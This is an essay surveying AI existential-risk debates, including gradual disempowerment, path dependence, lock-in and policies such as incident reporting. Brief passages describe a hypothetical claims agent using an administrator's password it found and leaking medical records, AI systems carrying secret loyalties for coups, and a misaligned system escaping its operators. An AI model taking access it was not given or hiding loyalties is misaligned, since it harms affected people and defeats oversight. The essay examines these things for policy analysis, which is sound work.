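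This scenario poses an existential risk without an intelligence explosion, but it still assumes machines that compete successfully with people in almost every role, which is not far short of superintelligence. It also ends with a society that people can no longer steer, which is one sense in which writers call the singularity uncontrollable. Solving alignment for individual systems would not prevent this outcome, since each system could do exactly what its owner asked while people as a whole lost influence.

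*Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies disempowerment in real conversations with chatbots, a smaller form than the permanent, society-wide disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The paper distinguishes the two but also connects them. If teams of people and AI are more productive, and their work expresses values the people would not have chosen by themselves, then economically and culturally important work could drift away from human values. Evidence of the smaller form is therefore at most evidence of an early stage of the larger one.

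The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario includes only feedback that makes things worse. People losing their jobs and influence would organise, vote, strike or riot, as they have in earlier upheavals. He also doubts that the result would be the same everywhere, because the European Union, China and the United States have different institutions. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, arguing that anyone who resists AI will tend to lose out to those who adopt it, and that a state with AI-run security forces could stop a revolt before it began. This makes resistance difficult, but it doesn't show that resistance would fail in every country. Jedlička doesn't claim that it would succeed, and he notes that a suppressed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades.

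Jedlička also distinguishes the technological singularity from a *social singularity*, a sharp break in society that people bring about because they expect the technological one. Such a break could happen even if the technology never arrived, and it could prevent the technology from arriving, making the prediction self-defeating. Bills to outlaw or slow superintelligence are a mild example of people acting on an expectation, but nothing so far amounts to a social singularity.

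### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe. On the decisive route, a single abrupt event causes it, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. On the accumulative route, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

Her illustration of the second route is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Fake images and personalised propaganda have destroyed much of people's trust in the news and in one another. Governments watch their citizens closely, and household devices are easy to hack. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Governments are too distrusted and too busy at home to cooperate, and they drift into wars. She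 calls this the perfect storm MISTER, after the initials of the risks: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

The two routes overlap more than their definitions suggest. The accumulative route also ends in a sudden, decisive event, which in the example is the blackout. The decisive route also depends on conditions that took time to develop. In Kasirzadeh's account, a superintelligence can spread its influence quickly because so much of the world's infrastructure is already connected. She distinguishes the routes most clearly by the source of the trouble, which is one very powerful system in the decisive route and many ordinary systems in the accumulative one. Gradual disempowerment fits neither description well, because it doesn't need a superintelligent attacker, a trigger or a collapse, and the economy might be booming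 throughout.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or permanently losing its prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as Covid-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. This supports the claim that an accumulative collapse could be global, but not the claim that it would be permanent, which is the weakest part of the hypothesis. The world recovered from Covid-19, and connections can also help recovery, since an undamaged region can send food, equipment and engineers to a damaged one.

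If the hypothesis is right, it affects policy in two ways. Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI for decisive risks, similar to nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulative risks, she recommends a network of regulators in different sectors who share data, much as financial regulators watch for problems that spread from bank to bank. She also rejects the usual separation between social risks, such as manipulation and job loss, and existential ones, because social risks might add up to existential ones. However, she accepts that not every social risk has existential implications. Social harms such as unfair loan refusals are wrong whether or not they contribute to existential risk.

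### The case for treating today's AI separately

The people who want a separate debate about today's AI rely on four premises, which don't all have equally good support.

One reason to separate existential risk from the responsible use of today's AI is that the evidence differs in kind. An auditor can count how often a hiring program rejects qualified women, but no superintelligence exists, so nobody can count how often one escapes control. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, argues that surveys of AI researchers collect personal opinions about unprecedented events, and that putting numbers on these opinions makes them look more solid than they are. The paper mainly criticizes longtermism, which it defines as the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions made today.

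Suppose, for example, that a research project reduces the chance of extinction by one in a billion, and that 100 trillion people would live in the future if humanity survived. The project then saves 100,000 lives on average, more than a safety law that is certain to save 10,000. If the true reduction is one in a trillion, the project saves only 100. Nobody can tell a one-in-a-billion effect from a one-in-a-trillion effect, so whether the project ranks above the law depends on a guess.

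This is a good objection to multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous populations, but concern about superintelligence doesn't depend on doing that. Someone who cares only about the eight billion people alive now, and who thinks the chance of extinction is 1%, would still expect 80 million deaths on average. The 1% is also a guess, but the risk would still justify concern if the guess were ten times too high. The title of *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday, sums up the principle that the worse a possible outcome is, the less probable it has to be to deserve attention. The evidence about current AI and the evidence about superintelligence also overlap more than they used to. The autonomous agents that carried out hacking attacks in 2026 did real damage, and researchers now study such cases for signs of how more capable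 systems might behave.

Another premise is that the two subjects need different experts. Work on hiring discrimination needs lawyers, social scientists and people who know the workplace, while work on controlling superintelligence mainly needs machine-learning and security researchers. Kasirzadeh quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2023 that his worries "are different" from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru. The fields are divided, but they share tools. Methods for working out how a model reaches its answers began as a way to check ordinary decisions, and alignment researchers now use related methods to look for hidden goals.

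The third premise is that attention and money are limited. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O’Sullivan contrasts the time governments spend on hypothetical machines with the situation of warehouse workers whose movements an algorithm directs and content moderators who suffer psychological harm from viewing violent and abusive material all day. Loi and colleagues, citing a 2023 overview on LessWrong, point out that the foundation Open Philanthropy had given $336 million to AI safety. But this money was diverted from work on AI's current harms only if it would otherwise have gone there. Donors strongly concerned about extinction might have spent it on pandemics instead.

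The final premise is that talk of superintelligence serves the companies that build AI. O'Sullivan argues that executives who warn of a dangerous technology present themselves as the only people responsible enough to develop it, and that this attracts investment and discourages democratic control. Loi and colleagues add that the extinction risk costs companies nothing in the near term, whereas rules on present harms would affect their business immediately.

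This argument was more convincing when the warnings came without proposals for strict regulation. Amodei now proposes a law that would let officials block training runs, which would cost large AI companies a great deal, although it might cost their smaller rivals more. Yudkowsky and Soares want to shut down frontier development, which is hard to explain as marketing. A company's motive for issuing a warning is a reason to check the warning, but doesn't make it false.

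Loi and colleagues also describe a causal chain that weakens their own case for separation. Violations of human rights could erode democracy, and weakened democracies might fail to cooperate against existential threats. They say this chain needs more research, but if it is real, someone who cares only about existential risk has a reason to care about the harms AI does today.

### A test of the distraction claim

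If attention is limited, people who hear about extinction should worry less about bias, misinformation and job losses. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this prediction in three online experiments with 10,800 participants.

Hoes and Gilardi ran the first experiment in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. Each time, they divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like those in the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was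 of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how much each would matter if it happened.

Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not make people rate AI as less capable of causing immediate harm. That rating rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by a smaller amount, which could have been chance, in the third. In every group of the third experiment, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

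One contrary result came from the second experiment, where people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the many hypotheses tested, the probability of such a large difference arising by chance was 5.1%, just above the usual 5% cut-off. The effect did not reappear in the larger third experiment, where the rating was a statistically insignificant 0.11 points higher. With 69 preregistered hypotheses, a few such results would appear by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

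The experiments are good evidence that reading a few headlines about existential risk does not make people less concerned about immediate harms. They do not settle whether the same is true in politics. A person can rate both risks highly, but a parliament with time for only one AI bill has to choose between them, as does a foundation with a fixed budget. Participants also read the headlines only once, whereas news coverage can go on for years. Hoes and Gilardi asked about support for AI policies in the second experiment, but the main text of their article does not report the results.

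The actions of governments and donors give mixed evidence on whether concern about existential risk displaces work on present harms. O'Sullivan observes that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned civil rights and labour but imposed its strongest duties on developers of very large models. President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025, which set back both concerns. In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not work on bias. That looks like displacement, although the institute's new priorities included fraud and child abuse images, which are present harms. In November 2023, after a year in which extinction warnings were often in the news, ten American foundations pledged over $200 million for public-interest work on AI.

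Fear of extinction may be a poor way to win public support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, who work partly in advocacy and campaigning, argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that it has not produced lasting public engagement. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI increased when the messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health. Campaigners worried about superintelligence therefore have a practical reason to talk about present harms, but supporters won over this way may be satisfied with laws that address only those harms.

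### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor give a different reason for keeping superintelligence out of policy. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they expect AI to spread as slowly as electricity did, though they present this as the median outcome, not a certainty. New methods may appear quickly, but companies still have to turn them into products, and hospitals, courts and factories have to change how they work before they can use those products safely. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control of AI through ordinary engineering, such as monitoring, limited permissions and emergency shut-offs.

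Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce uncertainty about AI and to build resilience. For example, if AI makes it easier to find flaws in software, a policy of resilience helps hospitals and power companies repair their systems faster. Non-proliferation would instead restrict who may have the AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such drastic measures would do harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology, by concentrating powerful AI in a few companies and leaving everyone dependent on them. *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by Narayanan published by the World Bank, summarizes the policy advice as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion."

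This is an argument against special rules for superintelligence, though people sometimes mistake it for an argument against regulating AI in general. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, points out that the argument does not extend to laws on deepfakes, misinformation, job losses or environmental damage.

Kokotajlo's group replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They dispute, among other things, that advanced AI will spread slowly, that its progress has strict speed limits, and that control will be enough without alignment. Another critique, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, argues mainly that even if AI's effects arrive gradually, they may not resemble those of earlier technologies, because an abnormal change can also begin gradually.

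Slow adoption is plausible for a hospital, which has patients to protect and regulators to satisfy. An AI company using its own models for research has neither constraint and can put a new model to work within days of training it. If AI speeds up AI research, as METR found at Anthropic, the most important adoption takes place inside a few companies. The argument from slow diffusion then applies much more to how quickly AI will change nursing or farming than to how quickly AI itself will improve.

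### Why "near-term" and "long-term" are poor labels

People often describe the two camps as near-term and long-term. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh objected to this division in *Bridging Near- and Long-Term Concerns about AI* (2019). They thought the camps had more in common than they realised, partly because work on the reliability and transparency of present systems also prepares for more powerful ones. The word "long-term" has since become even less suitable, because many people who worry about superintelligence expect it within a few years.

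In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone identify four separate choices behind the labels "near-term" and "long-term": whether to study present or more advanced AI, immediate or later effects, well-understood or speculative effects, and effects of any size or only extreme ones. These choices don't have to go together.

| Issue | AI required | Effects | Certainty | Possible scale |
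|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased lending model | Present | Immediate | Well documented | Many people |
| Surveillance that keeps a dictatorship in power | Present | Over decades | Uncertain | Extreme |
| AI help in designing a pathogen | Present or slightly better | Immediate once released | Disputed | Extreme |
| Rogue superintelligence | Far more advanced | Possibly within years | Speculative | Extreme |

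Only the lending model is "near-term" in every respect. The surveillance case needs no technical progress but could affect people not yet born, so it doesn't clearly belong to either side of a two-sided debate. Several of the risks in Kasirzadeh's scenario are hard to classify for the same reason.

In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas looked for a way people could cooperate without settling their underlying dispute. They borrowed legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people support the same decision for different reasons. For example, a religious believer and an atheist can both vote to protect a forest, the believer because God made it and the atheist because it prevents floods.

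There are signs of such agreement on AI. O'Sullivan, who considers superintelligence a story told for profit, nevertheless suggests developers could be required to prove their systems safe before release, and international agreements could limit the most dangerous research. Supporters of pacing want much the same. *AI is Not Normal Technology* says Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about policy, but for reasons that have more to do with AI being abnormal.

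In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explained why they found it hard to reach a middle ground with *AI 2027*. The two sides nevertheless wrote an essay together, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). They still disagreed about whether AI will transform the world within a decade, but agreed that AI works mostly like a normal tool until much stronger general AI appears. According to a summary of the essay, they also expected that, until at least 2029, AI would remain unsuitable for settings that demand very high reliability, and found that their policy priorities largely converged.

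Such agreements are fragile, because people who want a rule for different reasons will want different details. To keep the discussion going when this happens, Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher's *Resolving the Battle of Short- vs. Long-Term AI Risks* (2023) recommends distinguishing the assessment of a risk from the politics of risk. Assessment covers questions such as whether a misaligned system could escape its operators, while whether OpenAI profits from talk of extinction is a political question. In much of the argument between the camps, people treat an answer to one kind of question as an answer to the other.

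### One rule that serves both aims and one that divides them

Incident reporting can serve both aims. Suppose an insurance company's AI agent, while processing claims, uses an administrator's password it came across to finish faster and exposes the medical records of 3,000 customers. A privacy regulator wants to know whose records leaked, so that the company can warn those customers and limit the agent's permissions. A regulator concerned with loss of control cares about the same event because a model took access that nobody had given it. If ten companies report similar behaviour by the same model within a month, officials can see a pattern that no single company could see from its own incidents.

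The report helps both regulators only if it covers what the model did as well as what data was exposed. The number of exposed records is enough for a privacy notice, but officials judging the model's behaviour also need its version, its permissions, a log of its actions and any sign that it tried to hide them. Reports of near misses, where the agent used the password but exposed nothing, would also help them.

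Existing legal definitions of an incident only partly overlap. California's SB 53 mainly covers events that cause death or injury or increase the risk of a catastrophe, so it would probably not cover the insurance case. The EU's AI Act counts breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights as serious incidents, and could cover the case if the agent fell under its rules for high-risk systems. A single form that covered both definitions would cost companies little extra.

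The aims conflict over the publication of model weights. If a lender's model is freely available, a consumer group can run it on its own computers, submit 50,000 pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and repeat the test whenever it likes without asking anyone. If the model exists only on the developer's servers, the developer can limit the tests or change the model the next day. Open weights also let small companies and public bodies use AI without depending on a few large developers, which is one of O'Sullivan's main concerns.

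The same freedom is a problem for anyone worried about catastrophic misuse or loss of control. A person with a copy of the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests and run it where nobody monitors it. The danger is small for a weak model but grows with the model's abilities, so a reasonable policy may become reckless within two years as models improve.

A legal right of access for auditors would remove part of the conflict, because the consumer group could then test a closed model under fair conditions. But the developer would still decide who could use the model and at what price, and the dependence on a few companies would remain. People would then have to decide which danger they consider greater, and an incompletely theorised agreement could no longer help them.

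### Which separations hold

The singularity and existential risk are best analyzed separately, because evidence about one is often not evidence about the other. METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's models improve is evidence about whether runaway improvement has begun, but not about whether the result would be harmful. Likewise, a person can accept every step of the gradual disempowerment argument and still reject the idea of an intelligence explosion.

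The separation is only partly useful for policy. Controls on DNA synthesis make sense whatever one believes about superintelligence, but the value of rules for frontier AI depends on both how likely superintelligence is and how dangerous it would be. For example, a government that thinks a singularity is likely but harmless has no reason to delay it.

Superintelligence and today's AI can also be separated in analysis, as long as people separate them by the type of evidence and the size of the harm, not by date. In policy, the separation works for some rules but not others. One test is to suppose that one of the two dangers did not exist and ask whether the rule would still be worth having. If superintelligence were impossible, limits on error rates in lending would still be worth having, but a waiting period before a new model may help build its successor would lose most of its purpose. Incident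 reporting, protection for employees who report wrongdoing, and outside audits of the largest developers would be worth having even if only one of the dangers existed. Debating these shared rules separately for each danger is likely to produce duplicate forms and inspectors, with gaps between them, often at the same few companies.

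## How a present practice could change a later outcome

Rules such as incident reporting and outside audits could affect how superintelligence arrives only through a chain of causes that may run for years and can break at several points.

### What it means to shape the path

A practice shapes the path toward superintelligence if it meets two conditions. First, it must change the probabilities for when people build superintelligence, who builds it, whether safeguards come first, or who has oversight. Second, that change must last until superintelligence arrives or, if it never arrives, help explain why.

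The definition uses chances because nobody can run history twice. Suppose that if large developers have to admit outside evaluators, there is a 40% chance that adequate safeguards will exist before the first superintelligence, and that otherwise the chance is 35%. The rule then shapes the path by raising that chance five percentage points, even though in most possible futures it makes no difference to whether adequate safeguards exist in time. A rule that lowered the chance from 40% to 35% would shape the path just as much.

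The effect of a present practice can fade, even if the practice shapes what happens next. *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence* (Page, 2005) gives the example of early Stuart England, where local men took turns holding elected office. Who had held a seat last affected who got it next, but over time each man held it about equally often. Page uses a theorem about random processes to show how common this may be. If a process has a limited number of states, the chances of moving between them never change, and it can get from any state to any other, then its long-run behaviour doesn't depend on where it started.

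Suppose a country's oversight of AI is either strict or lax. Each year there is a 30% chance that strict oversight becomes lax, perhaps after an election, and a 10% chance that lax oversight becomes strict, perhaps after an accident. A country that starts strict has a 70% chance of being strict a year later, while one that starts lax has a 10% chance, so the gap is 60 percentage points. After three years the gap is 22 points, and after ten years it is less than one. In the long run each country is strict a quarter of the time.

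The fading matters more the later superintelligence arrives. If it arrives in three years, a strict law passed today still makes a difference of 22 points. If it takes ten, the law makes almost no difference unless people keep defending it. Someone who expects superintelligence soon therefore has more reason to want a rule passed quickly and less reason to insist that it be permanent.

A practice's effect can also disappear because another actor does what the first one stopped doing. Suppose the leading developer pauses for six months, and its nearest rival is two months behind and doesn't pause. The pause then delays the first superintelligence by at most two months, but it changes who builds it. Such substitution is more likely when developers are racing and each fears that caution will make it lose its position.

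### Changing the speed or the order

The most direct way is to change the speed of development. If eight generations of models lie between today's and superintelligence, and a government takes a month to review each one before the developer may use it internally, the reviews add eight months. The extra time helps only if people use it. Suppose that, without the reviews, superintelligence is 48 months away and adequate safeguards are 54 months away. Eight more months would let people finish the safeguards first, unless the reviews delayed safety researchers just as long, since they may need the newest models for their experiments.

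In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed *differential technological development*, which aims mainly to change the order in which technologies arrive. A society would delay harmful technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the harmful ones, rather than speed up or slow down technology in general. Bostrom applied the idea to AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Ord supports it in *The Precipice* because speeding up protection may be possible even where preventing a risky technology is too hard. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano also argues that order matters more than speed, because economic growth must eventually run into physical limits. In his view, faster growth now only brings a civilisation to those limits a little sooner, while the order in which it develops technologies could determine whether it reaches them at all.

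Computer security researchers who find a flaw in a program often tell its maker first and give the maker about 90 days to repair it before they publish. If an AI model is very good at finding flaws, its developer could similarly release it to hospitals, banks and makers of operating systems three months before anyone else.

It is often hard to tell which technologies are protective. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly as an alignment method, but it also helped turn language models into popular products, which drew more money into building larger ones. Funding safety research makes safeguards more likely to arrive before the systems they are for only if it speeds up the safeguards more than the systems.

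### Changing who leads and what institutions can do

A practice can also change who leads. If someone steals the model weights of a developer that is nine months ahead of its rivals, the lead may disappear immediately, so a rule that requires strong protection against theft helps whoever is ahead. Export controls on chips can affect one country's lead over another. A lead is valuable for safety because a developer can use part of it for extra testing. A developer that is nine months ahead can test for three more months and still be first, but one that is two weeks ahead can't.

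Who controls a superintelligence also depends on people inside the company or government that builds it. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on LessWrong, discusses AI-assisted coups. People could stage such a coup by giving AI systems secret loyalties, meaning hidden objectives that favour particular people. The post lists audits for secret loyalties among the possible defences. These audits could prevent a few people from taking control of a superintelligence, even if they did not delay its arrival. This is mostly theory so far, and the post notes that there has been little empirical work.

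Present practices can also affect later outcomes less directly, by building knowledge and institutions that later rules will need. In 1958, experts from the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries met in Geneva to work out how to detect nuclear tests. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground, largely because governments could not agree on the inspections needed to verify an underground ban.

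A law that lets officials block a dangerous training run works only if the government has staff who can judge whether a model is dangerous, a way to learn about incidents, and the legal power to demand documents. Suppose these take three years to set up, and clear signs of danger appear only one year before superintelligence. Only an agency that already existed could act on those signs in time, even if it had previously handled only lesser harms such as leaked medical records.

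In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) argues that no past technological change was a true singularity, because new norms and institutions eventually made each one governable. But he notes that governance of the printing press took decades, and he thinks AI governance will have to work at the speed of software. History therefore gives us reason to believe that institutions can adapt, but not that they will adapt in time if they start late.

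Finally, a practice can set a precedent. Page retells the political scientist Jacob Hacker's account of American health insurance. During the Second World War, wage controls stopped companies from raising pay but allowed them to add benefits, and some offered health insurance. Unions and workers came to expect it, and insurers built their business around employers. The controls ended long ago, but millions of Americans still get insurance through their jobs. The first legal definition of a dangerous AI model could persist in the same way if other legislatures copied it and companies organised their testing around it.

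### Path dependence and the urn

Economists call such persistence path dependence, because the outcome depends on earlier outcomes, not just on current conditions. Puffert's *Path Dependence* uses the example of railway track. The engineer George Stephenson built early railways with rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart because he knew that width from horse-drawn coal wagons near Newcastle. Most engineers since then have preferred wider track, but more than half of the world's railways use his width. It has persisted because trains have to fit the track, each railway gains from matching its neighbours, and conversion is expensive.

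A simple model called the Pólya urn shows why early events can have large effects. An urn contains one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour, then repeats this many times. A colour that gets ahead is more likely to be drawn and gain another ball. *The Enduring Appeal of the Probabilist's Urn* (Mailler, 2023) explains that the share of red eventually settles, but before the first draw every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely.

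Suppose the urn contains r red balls out of n. The next ball is red with probability r/n, so the expected share of red after one draw is

(r/n) × (r + 1)/(n + 1) + (1 − r/n) × r/(n + 1) = r/n

The expected share of red balls stays the same at every draw, so the expected final share equals the starting share. Adding one red ball to an urn with one ball of each colour raises the expected final share of red from 1/2 to 2/3. Adding one to an urn with 50 of each raises it only to 51/101, or about 0.505. The chance that red ends up in the majority rises from 50% to 75% in the first case, but only to about 54% in the second.

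The economist W. Brian Arthur studied competition between technologies using more general urns, in which the chance of adding a colour can be any function of its present share (reviewed in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*, 2025). His *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* concluded that small events don't always average out and can determine which technology gains the market. Whether they do depends on the strength of the feedback. *Increasing Returns to Scale in Heterogeneous Populations* (Cowan, 1986) reports Arthur's finding that if a technology's advantages keep growing with use, one technology ends up with the whole market, though nobody can predict which. If the advantages stay constant or shrink, the effects of early events fade, and two technologies with equal numbers of natural supporters each get half the market.

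Puffert gives a numerical example that could apply to a choice between two methods of testing AI models, A and B. Half of the developers get a value of 10 from A and 8 from B, and the other half get the reverse. Every ten earlier adoptions add 1 to a method's value, perhaps because more auditors know how to use it. Once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, even developers who would have preferred B choose A, so A's lead can only grow. A regulator that decided the first 21 choices could therefore determine which method all later developers use. If the regulator instead assigned 21 choices to A when B was already 50 adoptions ahead, B would still lead by 29, and every later developer would choose B.

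This part of the model fits AI policy well. Test methods, reporting forms, legal definitions and auditors' training all become more useful as more people adopt them, and all are hard to replace. Some areas of policy have also been shaped by more past decisions than others. Rules for AI that helps build its successors are so new that one law could have a large influence. But the concentration of computing power in a few companies results from many years of investment, and one more rule is unlikely to change it much.

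The Pólya urn fits AI policy less well in other respects. Page points out that the order of past draws makes no difference in the urn, because only the number of balls of each colour matters. In AI policy, it may matter a great deal whether a safety test comes before or after a developer deploys a model. Each ball in the urn also counts equally, whereas one disaster or technical breakthrough could outweigh years of ordinary policy.

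A strict AI rule can also mobilise opponents who later remove it, as happened to President Biden's executive order. This resembles the balancing urn that Page describes, in which drawing a red ball adds a blue one and drawing a blue ball adds a red one, so the share of red always returns to one half. Mailler discusses a wider class of urns whose final mix is the same whether they start with one ball of each colour or with a million red balls and one black.

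Another difference is that people can plan, unlike balls in an urn. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued that people who foresee a bad outcome and can coordinate have good reason to avoid it. For example, the owner of a better technology can sell it below cost until it catches on. Puffert replies that in the cases economists study, people typically didn't know in time which outcome to avoid. Foresight is poor in AI too, but there are few frontier developers, so coordination should be easier than it was among thousands of typewriter buyers.

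Leech and colleagues report the computer scientist Sara Hooker's argument that neural networks won a "hardware lottery". Companies had spent billions of dollars developing chips to draw realistic scenes in video games, and these chips happened to be good at the arithmetic that neural networks need. Leech and colleagues consider this explanation incomplete, since the breakthrough also depended on many other innovations. Still, it suggests that a decision can greatly affect AI even if the people who make it are thinking about something else.

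### The Collingridge dilemma

The urn example is a reason to act early only if people know which colour they want. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why they often don't. A new technology is easy to change, but its effects are unknown. By the time the effects are known, the technology is so much a part of the economy that changing it is slow and expensive.

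Chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) around 1930 as safe gases for refrigerators. Scientists did not discover until 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, and by then refrigerators and spray cans all over the world contained them. Governments agreed in 1987 to reduce their use and later phased them out almost completely. Governments can therefore sometimes control a technology after it is in wide use, although doing so is difficult. In this case, it helped that only a few companies made CFCs and that substitutes were available.

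An early AI rule might target the wrong thing. A law that covers only models trained with enormous computing power would miss dangerous models if developers learn to train them on modest hardware, as Kembery expects. Waiting for certainty is also risky, because a fast intelligence explosion could leave only months between learning AI's effects and losing the ability to change them.

Collingridge favoured decisions that people can correct later. A developer that keeps a new model on its own servers for six months can still publish the weights afterwards, but it can't undo publication. However, a rule that is easy to correct is also easy to abolish, and its effect may fade before superintelligence arrives. A permanent agency that can revise its own technical thresholds avoids some of this trade-off between correctability and durability, because the agency remains even when its rules change.

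### Lock-in

Lock-in is the extreme case of path dependence, in which an arrangement becomes almost impossible to change. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) ask whether AI could make lock-in possible on an unprecedented scale. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. Their argument doesn't require superintelligence.

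They make three claims about what would be technically feasible. The first is that AI systems could preserve detailed values without losing information. If each copy of a digital record has a 1% chance of an error in a given place, and the errors are independent, then the majority of three copies is wrong there only about 0.03% of the time. More copies reduce that chance further, and storing them in different places protects them against local disasters. The second claim is that institutions run by AI could keep acting on those values. If a system's goals might have drifted, the institution could consult a fresh copy of the original, or ask many copies and follow the majority. The third is that such an institution could last for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself.

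Past governments fell for reasons that might no longer apply. Leaders died and their successors wanted different things, foreign armies invaded, or soldiers refused to put down a revolt. AI systems needn't age, a world government would have no foreign enemies, and an army of loyal machines would not change sides.

The second of the three claims is the weakest because it requires a solution to alignment. Finnveden and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out every source of drift. They argue mainly that lock-in is feasible, not that it is likely, and few people may want to create an institution they could never change. Lock-in need not be bad. It could permanently guarantee basic rights, for example, and some stability may be necessary to stop a future dictator from locking in something worse.

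Lock-in can make a practice's temporary effects permanent. In the example of strict and lax oversight, the starting point eventually stops mattering because a country can always move from one to the other. If superintelligence arrived after three years and permanently fixed whichever form of oversight was in place, the 22-point gap would never close. A law whose influence might otherwise have faded within a decade could then affect the whole future.

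### How a practice can make matters worse

A pause can let unused hardware pile up. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year, and governments ban larger training runs for three years but let companies keep making chips. When the ban ends, developers can jump straight to using eight times as much computing power as before. Without the ban, they would first have built models with two and then four times as much, and learned from what went wrong.

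This is a good argument against a badly designed pause, but it gives little reason to think superintelligence would arrive sooner than with no pause at all. Without the pause, companies could have trained the largest model on the same date or earlier. The build-up of chips makes progress more abrupt and wastes part of the delay. Companies may also buy fewer chips if they can't use them for larger models. Limiting the stock of chips along with the training runs would reduce the jump further.

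Rules can also move development to less careful actors. Say there is an 80% chance that a careful developer builds superintelligence first, with a 5% risk of disaster, and a 20% chance that a careless one does, with a 20% risk. The total risk is 8%. Now a rule that binds only the careful developer cuts its risk to 4% but also cuts its chance of being first to 60%. The total becomes

0.60 × 0.04 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 10.4%

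The rule has made the careful developer safer but increased the total risk to the world. If the lead shifted less, say from 80% to 78%, the total risk would fall to about 7.5%, so the argument depends on how many customers, researchers and investors move.

Some rules protect incumbents because compliance takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. A cost of $10 million a year is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but 20% for one that earns $50 million. As Leech and colleagues observe, AI already favours a few well-funded organisations because training a model costs a great deal and each use of it costs very little. Exempting small developers helps them, except those about to outgrow the exemption. Having only a few large developers could improve or reduce safety, since they are easier to inspect and can agree more easily on limits, but also have more power over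 the officials who inspect them.

False assurance is harder to notice because the rule appears to be working. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous. With no test available, developers keep all 1,000 under tight restrictions, and a fifth of the dangerous ones, 20 models, still cause serious harm. Now suppose a test catches 60 of the dangerous models, and developers withdraw them. The other 40 pass, so developers lift their restrictions. If four-fifths of those 40 then cause serious harm, the total rises from 20 to 32. The test was useful, but harm increased because developers removed other safeguards in response to the results. Similarly, before the 2008 financial crisis, many investors relied on top credit ratings for mortgage securities and didn't examine the loans behind them.

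### What would confirm or refute each route

Makrehchi proposes five tests of whether AI is still developing like an ordinary technology. The test most relevant to governance is whether audits, adversarial testing and incident reports reliably reduce harm, or whether harm grows faster than oversight. Another is whether AI systems substantially improve their own training without human oversight. This had not happened at Anthropic as of October 2026, when people still directed the research there. The remaining tests are whether simple trends still predict performance, whether computing power, energy and data still limit progress, and whether schools, labour markets and the law adapt within years.

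These tests can show whether governance as a whole is keeping up, but not whether a particular practice is the reason. Harm might fall after an audit law because the audits worked, or because the new models were easier to supervise. To tell which, researchers would have to compare developers covered by the law with similar developers that aren't, or compare the same developer before and after the law took effect.

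| Route | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | After a delay, every developer reaches a given ability later than forecast | A rival reaches it on the original date |
| Order | Defenders repair most flaws before attackers have the same tools | Safety research mainly produces more capable models |
| Who leads | A careful leader's margin grows, and it spends part of it on testing | Rivals catch up through theft or their own discoveries |
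| Institutions | Officials use existing powers to stop a dangerous model in time | In an emergency, governments have to start from nothing |
| Precedent | A rule survives the loss of its original supporters, and other countries copy it | The next government repeals it at little cost |
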